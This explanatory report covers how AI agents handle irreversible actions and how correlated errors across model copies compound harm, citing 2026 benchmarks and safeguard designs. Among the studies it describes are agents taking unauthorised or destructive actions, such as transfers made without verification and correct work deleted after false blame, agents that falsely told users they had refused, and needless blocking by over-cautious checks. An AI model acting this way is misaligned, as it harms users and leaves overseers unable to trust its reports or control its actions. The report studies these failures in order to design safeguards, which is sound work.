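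In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that taxes fail because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it on a limited scale. After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to allow the release or withdraw the algorithm.

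## How AI agents handle actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a tool call. In the warehouse example, the sale was known to be permanent, and the AI could compare it with waiting. Real agents have to work out for themselves which actions are permanent, and in experiments from 2026, they often acted first and checked afterwards.

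### How common these actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. The estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic's own model, Claude, judged roughly 8,000 of these calls to be irreversible, based on the instructions and conversation around each one.

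Anthropic's staff couldn't read the calls because of privacy rules, so they could check Claude's judgements only where they had internal data. They also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. Claude judged each call separately, which can hide harm that builds up over several steps. For example, deleting a backup does no damage while the original exists, but it means a later mistake with the original can't be undone.

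The share also depends on whether one counts calls or tasks. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where a single task can involve many small file edits, which increase the total number of calls. If every call had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. In practice, some agents probably make many such calls and others none.

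A small share of an agent's calls can cause most of the harm. Suppose 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible, and it gets 1% of both kinds of call wrong. A reversible mistake causes 1 unit of harm, and an irreversible one causes 500. In 100,000 calls, the agent makes 992 reversible mistakes, which cause 992 units of harm, and 8 irreversible ones, which cause 4,000. The irreversible mistakes therefore cause 80% of the harm. At these rates, they cause more than half of it whenever an irreversible mistake does over 124 times as much harm as a reversible one.

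### Agents that act before they check

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when not to act. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for a single change that makes acting wrong in the second, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first task and either refuses the second or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

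The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and held back on 65.4% of the others. Claude completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%, and was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. On average, the models wrongly acted about twice as often as they wrongly failed to act.

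In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. An agent can repeat a search for seats but may not be able to reverse a cancellation, so it should search first. This adds almost no work when the agent has to do both steps anyway.

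In tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the agents' failures happened after a tool had already returned evidence of it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had refused. A user who believes this has no reason to look for the damage while there is still time to limit it.

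The models were no more cautious when an action would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that asked for a change and on 61.8% of those that asked only for information. About half the tasks asked only for information, so the scores measure how well the models judged when to stop, not how often they made irreversible mistakes. Each model attempted each task only once.

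The newest models in that test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied some newer models on the narrower question of whether an agent would damage correct work after someone wrongly blamed it for a fault. In each of their 365 tasks, the work is correct at the start, and the agent can find evidence that supports it but not the facts that would disprove the accusation. The right response is therefore to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

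Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a connection error. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate after acknowledging that it had no replacement and that the site could not offer secure connections without it. In 59% of the runs where Claude Opus 5 damaged the work, it had first cited the evidence that the work was correct. Like the models that stated one cost ratio and acted on another, these agents could describe the right consideration and still not act on it.

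How often a model does damage also depends on the software that runs it. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27.3% of runs in the coding tool Claude Code and 43.1% of runs in another, OpenCode. An operator who tests a model in one tool and deploys it in another may get a very different rate of damage.

### Classifying an action before taking it

An operator can decide in advance which actions need protection. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose sorting actions into five classes, based on what it would take to recover after an action has succeeded as requested.

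| Class | What recovery takes | Example from their registry | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Saving a version in Git, a tool that tracks changes to files | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget that a person has approved |
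| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the result | Overwriting rows in a database | Never act without a person's authorisation |

They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Of these, 333 change nothing and 115 make irreversible changes. That is 21% of all the tools and 57% of those that change anything. Both shares are far larger than Anthropic's 0.8%, but they count the tools available, while Anthropic's figure counts calls to tools. The classes also use their own definition of irreversibility.

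A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. Rules can lower the class for a narrow, clearly defined use, and any call the system doesn't recognise goes into R4. A database command that starts with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can also run a function that changes something, so that word alone is not enough to lower the class.

Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state. The agent, or the person it acts for, must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might meet the first requirement, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to reverse a change.

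A backup cannot undo a disclosure. If an AI agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, the sender still has the list, so restoring it from a backup doesn't help. The harm comes from what the other company now knows, and deleting the message doesn't remove that knowledge.

Restoring the earlier state can also destroy work that someone has done since. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated agent edit a file and then a simulated colleague edit another paragraph of it. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy removed both changes. A method that compared all three versions removed only the agent's change, and when both had edited the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. Operators testing an undo procedure should therefore check that it removes the mistake and preserves later work.

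The effects of some tools were harder to undo than the tools' labels suggested. Git's documented way of undoing a saved version worked in ordinary cases, but it lost information when the agent was partway through merging two sets of changes. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a more elaborate editor.

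The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. One researcher, also with AI assistance, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft label, and 67 were higher than it, mostly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi say this review is not an independent check. They do not claim that the labels are accurate throughout or that the system reduces harm in real use.

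Their classes also did not reduce how often an agent has to ask a person. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and counted the calls at which each policy would have asked. A simple policy of asking before any call that writes would have asked 1,895 times, and theirs 1,904 times. But their policy would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for the simple one. That advantage came entirely from treating web pages as a route by which private data might leak. When they treated visits to web pages as ordinary reading, their policy also paused only 18.

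### Choosing a safeguard

Operators can make an agent check before it acts, save the earlier state, or ask a person, or they can remove its ability to take the action. The right choice depends on the kind of mistake they expect and on whether anyone could repair it.

Automatic checks catch malformed actions quickly. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested one on 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions that run programs. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones, or 7% when it let the most ambiguous cases through. It typically took under three milliseconds. Checking also helps when agents edit code. If a file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits that gave line numbers changed the wrong lines without any warning in 99.1% of trials. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never did, because they failed when the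 text didn't match.

If invalid commands are rare, most warnings may be false, as with the clinic's test, but the agent can usually deal with a false warning by rechecking. The larger limitation is that the check covers only whether a command is valid as written, so a well-formed command to delete the wrong database passes.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a check on whether an agent has good grounds to act. It stops a tool call if a required detail is missing, if the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or if nobody has approved a binding commitment. The agent then asks for the detail, makes one limited attempt to verify the fact, or hands the decision to a person. They cite a failure Microsoft's testers identified, in which an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deleted the whole database table. With this kind of check, the agent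 could have asked which record the user meant.

Saving the earlier state suits private files and databases that only the operator can see. The save has to succeed before the agent acts, and if it fails, the agent should treat the action as irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs, only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for a private saved copy. All 15 could be undone exactly in simulation, but this spared ordinary users just one request for approval.

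Asking a person for approval works only if the agent asks before it acts. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That can work well for code that the user can still change, but interrupting the agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

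Mao and colleagues measured what happens when software enforces the pause. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four coding tools, with the same false accusations as before. In one version, the agent's instructions included an evidence rule against deleting or reversing verified work without new evidence that the agent could check. In a second, an irreversible-action gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. A third version turned on the gate only when the recent conversation suggested that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

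| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent accepted the blame | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Irreversible-action gate | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate armed by warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The written rule did nearly as well as the gate and is much easier to add, but the gate works even after an agent has accepted the blame, since it doesn't rely on the agent to follow an instruction. Every accusation in the experiment was false, so an agent that refused all changes would have had a perfect record. The results therefore can't show how often these safeguards would block a needed repair.

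The strictest option is to remove an agent's ability to take actions that cannot be undone. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that nothing else is enough when an irreversible loss could be large. In their model, AI agents that serve customers can send money out of the firm. In the worst case they consider, 0.59% of sessions include an unrecoverable transfer of at least $50,000. The firm wants the average loss in its worst 1% of sessions to be at most $2,500.

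Catastrophic transfers would account for 59% of those worst sessions, so the average loss in them is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $29,500. In the simulation it is about $148,000, because most of the transfers exceed the $50,000 minimum. Under the model's assumption that human review and undo procedures have no effect on these transfers, they cannot bring the average down to $2,500. To reach that figure, the firm has to make nearly all such transfers impossible.

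This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, which is reasonable for review after a transfer, but a person who must approve a transfer before the money leaves can stop it. If prior approval stopped 90% of the catastrophic transfers, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions would fall from $148,000 to about $14,800. Reducing it to $2,500 would require stopping more than 98%. The gate in the false-blame experiment cut damaging runs by 72%, and the check proposed by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions. These tests measured different things, and the figures in the financial model are illustrative, but they suggest that partial safeguards can be far from sufficient when a single loss is very large.

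For actions that cannot be undone, Nagaraj and Lee recommend either withholding permission from the agent or sending the action through a separate path, outside the agent, with its own authorisation. The second option keeps the service available. An agent could prepare a payment that only a member of staff can release, or draft an email that it cannot send. For deletions, the agent could move files to a holding area, where a separate program deletes them after 30 days, so mistakes could be reversed until then.

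### How much work to leave unreviewed

Reviewing every action may cost more than it saves. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple formula for the balance. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action when almost all the others have been reviewed. The average cost per action is

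T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The first term is the cost of review and the second is the harm. The constant β measures how far errors spread. It is above zero when one unreviewed action can build on another. For example, a purchasing agent might misread a supplier's page and place forty bad orders before the monthly review. When β is above zero, the harm grows faster than the share of unreviewed work, so the harm curve is convex.

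The cost is lowest where its slope, −c + h + 2βha, is zero. This gives

a = (c − h) / (2βh).

If the result is above 1, nothing needs review, and if it is below 0, everything does. If the errors have no spread, the answer is always to review everything or nothing, depending on whether h is larger than c. The table uses β = 1.5, as the book does, and sets the cost of a review at 1.

| Expected harm per action (h) | Best share to leave unreviewed | Cost at the best share | Cost if nobody reviews anything |
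|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0% | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Reviewing everything always costs 1, so too much review can waste at most that amount, while too little can cost several times as much. When the expected harm is 0.8, reviewing everything costs less than 1% more than the best policy, while reviewing nothing doubles the cost. An operator who is unsure of h should therefore lean towards review, unless h is clearly small.

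The formula gives the share of actions to review but not which ones, and Darapaneni and colleagues recommend setting the share separately for each class of action. Suppose 8 of 1,000 actions are irreversible, with an expected harm of 50 each, and the other 992 have an expected harm of 0.1 each. The average is about 0.5. An operator who applied the formula to this average would leave a third of all actions unreviewed, including some of the irreversible ones, at a total cost of about 916. Reviewing only the 8 irreversible actions would cost 8 + 992 × 0.25 = 256.

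The formula assumes that a reviewer catches every mistake. If reviewers missed a tenth of the harm from the 8 irreversible actions, the total would rise to 296, still less than a third of 916. Nobody has estimated h or β for a real agent, as the book acknowledges, so the formula is better for comparing policies than for setting an exact share. To estimate h and β, an operator could log an agent's actions for some weeks, have people check a random sample, and record how far each mistake spread before anyone noticed.

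### The cost of needless stops

A safeguard that blocks too many legitimate actions also does harm, because people wait for answers and may turn it off. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured both missed hazards and wrongly blocked actions in 144 scenarios with seven families of models. Their check blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and usability in the authorised scenarios was between 75% and 92%.

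The value of this check depends on how rare hazardous actions are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are hazardous, and the usability figure is the share of legitimate actions that still go through. The check would then block about 9 hazardous actions and needlessly stop between 79 and 248 legitimate ones. It is worthwhile if a hazardous action does at least 9 to 28 times as much harm, roughly, as a needless stop. Many irreversible actions would be that harmful, but an edit that the user can reverse in seconds would not. Because of this difference in harm, the earlier cut-off formula implies that an agent should stop at a much lower probability of error before an irreversible action than before a reversible one.

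Developers have had little reason to find this balance. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that most tests of agents reward finishing the task, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail scores better than one that asks. They cite research showing that some graders give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Kalai and colleagues described a similar grading problem for chatbots. Paired tests, like those in AgentAbstain, penalize needless stops as much as reckless actions.

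Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Two estimates support this argument for reversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested a policy under which agents ask before compensable actions as well as irreversible ones. Agents following it would have interrupted people at about 22% of their calls in ordinary tasks. If an agent's calls resembled those in Anthropic's sample, asking only before irreversible actions would produce about 8 requests per 1,000 calls, few enough for a person to read each one.

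## Shared and separate errors when one model makes many decisions

If a thousand farmers ask a thousand different advisers how much fertiliser to use, some will be told to use too much and others too little. If they all ask one AI model, its mistakes may go the same way on every farm, with too much fertiliser everywhere in some years and too little in others. The errors can average to zero in both cases. Error correlation, r, measures how closely the errors of two decisions move together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Whether a high correlation increases the harm depends on how the decisions combine to cause it.

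### When harm depends on the pooled result

Suppose 1,000 farms drain into one lake, and the harm to the lake depends on the average amount of fertiliser they use. Each farm's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the sum of N errors consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average error = (1 − r)σ²/N + rσ².

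Adding farms shrinks (1 − r)σ²/N towards zero but leaves rσ² unchanged. With σ = 1 and independent errors, the variance for 1,000 farms is 0.001. With r = 0.68, a value researchers have measured for copies of one language model, the variance is about 0.68. The Jensen gap is roughly proportional to the variance, so if the harm curve is convex, the extra harm to the lake is about 680 times as large.

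Shared errors can also push the lake past a danger level. Suppose algae take over if the farms exceed the right amount by an average of 2 units. With independent errors, the average has a standard deviation of 0.03 and never gets close to that level. If r = 0.68 and the average follows a bell curve, it crosses the level in about 0.8% of years, which gives a 32% chance of at least one crossing in 50 years. The harm to each farm's own crop is the same in both cases, because it depends only on that farm's error.

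Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of independent deciders:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

A thousand farms with a correlation of r = 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This equivalent number never exceeds 1/r, however many farms there are, so even a correlation of 0.2 limits it to 5.

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) analyzes an adviser who spreads farms over several models. Each farm still follows one model, and some get a less accurate one, but the errors partly cancel across farms. If the second-best model has a mean squared error 10% higher than the best, and a quarter of each model's squared error is common to all its users, Belgaid's formula implies that moving some farms to the second model is worthwhile when the square of the farms' average error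 counts more than 0.2 times as much as the average of their squared errors.

Belgaid applied the model to nine machine-learning methods and five Moroccan cereal systems, and let the average squared error on farms rise by at most 10%. The best mix of methods reduced the modelled loss by 11% to 42%. Belgaid assumed values for the weight of the pooled harm and the common share of the error, so these figures are illustrative. They also depend on different models erring independently. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' common errors, the reduction fell to between 1% and 16%, and at 0.95 it practically disappeared.

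### When one wrong act does all the damage

Suppose 100 AI agents can each access the same confidential file, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly publishing it. The first publication does all the damage. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent publishes the file is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the agents are identical copies that always decide alike, the chance is 1%.

In both cases, an average of one agent in the hundred acts wrongly. Independent errors produce one or two wrong acts most of the time, while identical errors produce none 99% of the time and a hundred the other 1%. The table shows how the comparison changes with the harm.

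| How the harm arises | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrong act does 1 unit of harm | 1 unit on average | 1 unit on average |
| The first wrong act does all the damage | 63% chance | 1% chance |
| Damage occurs only after five wrong acts | 0.3% chance | 1% chance |
| Harm is the square of the number of wrong acts | 2 units on average | 100 units on average |

Real copies of a model fall between the two columns, since they may see different inputs or sample their answers at random. If the hundred agents make a single shared decision 68% of the time and decide independently otherwise, their errors have a correlation of 0.68 and the chance that the file gets out is 21%. Identical copies are less likely to let any one file out, but over 100 unrelated files they also have a 63% chance of publishing at least one wrongly, and all hundred copies then publish it.

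### The unilateralist's curse

People with good intentions and unbiased judgement can face the same problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, and the one with the most optimistic estimate goes ahead. In a real case from the paper, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few would do little harm.

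In their model, an initiative has a true value V. Each of N people estimates it with an independent error that averages zero, and acts if the estimate is positive. If V is negative, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ,

where F(−V) is the probability that one person's error is too small to make the initiative look good. With V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single person acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The average of their estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, but the highest estimate decides, and it drifts further from the truth.

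The assumption that errors are independent matters as much as the assumption that they are unbiased. In this example, the chance of a wrong act is 82% if the ten agents' errors are independent, about 44% if the errors have a correlation of 0.68, and 16% if they are identical. Copies of one model are therefore less prone to the curse than a group of people who judge independently.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an initiative, as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can with their vetoes. If 100 independent AI reviewers must all approve a change and each wrongly objects 1% of the time, together they block about 63% of good changes.

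Two of the three remedies that Bostrom and his co-authors propose are sharing information and raising the threshold for action. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may be impractical, and sometimes sharing the information is the act in dispute. They can also require a higher estimate before acting, because someone who is alone in favour has probably overestimated. If the true values of initiatives average zero and vary as much as the errors do, the best cut-off for the estimate is 0 when one person can act, 0.54 when two can and 1 when four can.

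The third remedy is to let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Members can obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and a conference the next year produced guidelines. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the curse. It would be hard to persuade a group of scientists to accept that rule, but an operator of AI agents can easily adopt a version of it by giving only one agent permission to act.

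### Objections to the curse

Some critics say that only naive people suffer from the unilateralist's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers scientists who each decide whether to publish a possibly dangerous paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and a rational scientist takes into account that the others probably had doubts in that case. But if everyone always stayed silent for this reason, nobody could learn anything from their silence, so the best strategy is to publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists whose private judgements are each right 75% of the time, and a paper equally likely to be good or harmful, a scientist who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15%. The table compares this strategy with other rules.

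| Rule for 15 scientists | Chance of publishing a harmful paper | Chance of withholding a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own judgement | 99% | close to 0% |
| Each publishes 15% of the time if in favour | 43% | 18% |
| One chosen scientist decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Rationality therefore reduces the curse, but the group still does worse on average than one member deciding alone. Voting works far better, but its 2% figure depends on the judgements being independent, so fifteen copies of one model would gain much less from it.

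Another objection is that much progress came from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and that their principle seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that other pressures may have made people too cautious, so the curse could have pushed behaviour closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* answers that those pressures still exist, including loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. It argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress, and that people who want to stop an action should point to its specific harms.

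Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks that institutions already contain the problem in many fields. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. For AI agents, the practical test is whether anything would stop one agent's mistake before it does damage.

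### When one correct decision is enough

Sometimes a person is harmed only if every decision-maker is wrong about them. Suppose a good borrower applies to five lenders whose models each make mistakes 10% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is one in 100,000 if the errors are independent and 10% if they are identical. But independent errors also make it easier for a bad borrower to get a loan, which puts lenders at risk. A bad borrower who applies to the same five lenders needs only one mistaken approval, and the chance of getting one is 41% if the errors are independent and 10% if they are identical.

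Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate how often applicants are rejected by every firm. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the rankings had been random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have received none.

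In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that this shows much harm. They argue that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, and that the number of jobs stays the same however firms choose. If a second firm uses the same ranking as the first, it hires the runner-up. Their argument is weaker for loans, since a lender can usually refuse everyone below a fixed score. They accept that if firms also hired by a fixed score, separate models would give each applicant a better chance.

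They are more persuaded by the objection that several independent models contain more information than one. In one theoretical model they discuss, many firms with independent, equally accurate algorithms end up hiring only the best candidates. But a single system that combined all those algorithms could do at least as well, if someone could build it.

Several models trained on the same data may still make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining with fresh randomness can reduce the first kind but not the second. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group that reliably repays loans. A random sample of 2,000 past borrowers has a 14% chance of including nobody from that group. If five lenders all train on a sample that misses the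 group, all five may refuse everyone in it. If each lender uses a separate sample, the chance that all five samples miss the group is about one in 22,000.

### How correlated language models' errors are

Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. These percentages are not values of r, and some wrong answers may be more plausible than others.

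*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r in a market where ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that did badly in the design search described earlier, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy on its own. Raising the number of agents from 5 to 40 made no clear difference. Across four small model families, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

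Part of the correlation comes from preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of 70-billion-parameter models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. The same training can therefore improve each copy while making a crowd of copies less useful. All the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have made the correlations higher than they would be on other questions.

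Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events from a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since even two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and so make the same error on each toss. But all three models also tended to overestimate how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The variance formula leaves out this kind of shared bias, and averaging does not remove it.

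In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions requiring a rough estimate of a quantity. When copies of a model answered the same question, their answers varied independently around the model's usual answer. But their errors were correlated because the usual answer was often wrong, and every copy shared that error. The shared error made up about 91% of the variance, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators.

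Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by 74% to 79% if the answers to each question had been unbiased. Letting copies of the model discuss their answers for three rounds removed 93% of the disagreement among them but almost none of the shared error.

### Simulated markets

A shared response to information can also be useful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies language models as traders. It divides each trade into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. The remainders cancel out across many traders if they are independent, but if they are correlated, the variance formula applies and part of them does not cancel.

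The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. The remainder of a single model had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of such models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 and an effective number of independent models of about two. More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate observations.

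They then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of a language model and the others traded at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when there were more language models. Their judgments of whether the asset was too cheap or too expensive were alike and correct, so their similar trades moved the price toward the true value.

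In another version, every trader read the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. This reversed the benefit, and with only language models trading, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

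The misleading comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures obedience to instructions. A trader that ignored them might have done better, but one bad source would still have misled every trader that trusted it. Price swings grew with the share of language models among the traders, even when the comments were neutral. Each simulation used copies of a single model, so the experiments did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted the misinformation.

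### What mixing models can and cannot fix

When harm depends on the pooled result, mixing models reduces the part of the error that belongs to one model. Suppose the correlation is 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, as Begin and colleagues found. If an operator spreads a very large number of decisions evenly over M equally accurate models, the variance of the average error is

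(0.40 + 0.28/M)σ².

This is 0.68σ² for one model, 0.54σ² for two and 0.47σ² for four. It never falls below 0.40σ², so mixing models can remove at most about 40% of the extra harm to the lake. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly proves that when models' answers are combined and every pair of models is equally correlated, adding more models does not necessarily drive the error rate to zero.

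Mixing different models may also bring in worse ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each one. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, and the best single model on 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of questions, but the majority often chose a wrong answer because models that were wrong usually chose the same one.

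Choosing models from different companies is a weak way to get independent errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns shared by their written answers. On ten unrelated tests, after correcting for chance, the group of pairs with the fewest shared patterns agreed on wrong answers about half as much as the group with the most, but their agreement was still above zero. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict this agreement in the same way. An operator with enough cases whose outcomes are known can measure the correlation of errors directly.

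Using a mix of models does not remove errors that come from outside the models. Ross and colleagues point out that traders with different models still react alike if they read the same news or run out of cash at the same time. Likewise, AI agents with different models will still share errors if they rely on the same faulty database. To avoid this, the operator has to use separate sources of information as well as different models.

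When a single wrong act is enough to cause the harm, mixing models raises the risk. A hundred identical copies have a 1% chance of publishing the confidential file. If the operator replaces them with 20 copies each of five independent models, the chance rises to 4.9%. The operator would do better to reduce the number of agents that can act alone, or to require a second approval.

The value of a second approval depends on r. If each of two agents approves a bad action with probability p, the chance that both do is

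p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 1%, an independent second agent reduces the risk from 1% to 0.01%. A copy with r = 0.68 reduces it only to 0.68%, and a different model with r = 0.40 reduces it to 0.41%. These correlations come from quiz questions and could be quite different for rare, dangerous actions, so an operator should test the pair on planted bad actions. Mixing models is useful when one agent checks another, even though it is harmful when each model can act alone.

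### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover. As AI replaces human work and judgement, the economy, culture and government depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. These changes could reinforce one another until people can no longer recover their influence.

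The variance formula supports one small step in this argument, that the effects of many small decisions need not cancel out if the decisions share an error. It does not show that the errors tend to reduce human influence, since an unbiased shared error is as likely to push one way as the other. It also does not show that losses in one institution cause losses in others, or that there is a point beyond which people cannot regain lost influence. Those premises need evidence about how institutions behave.
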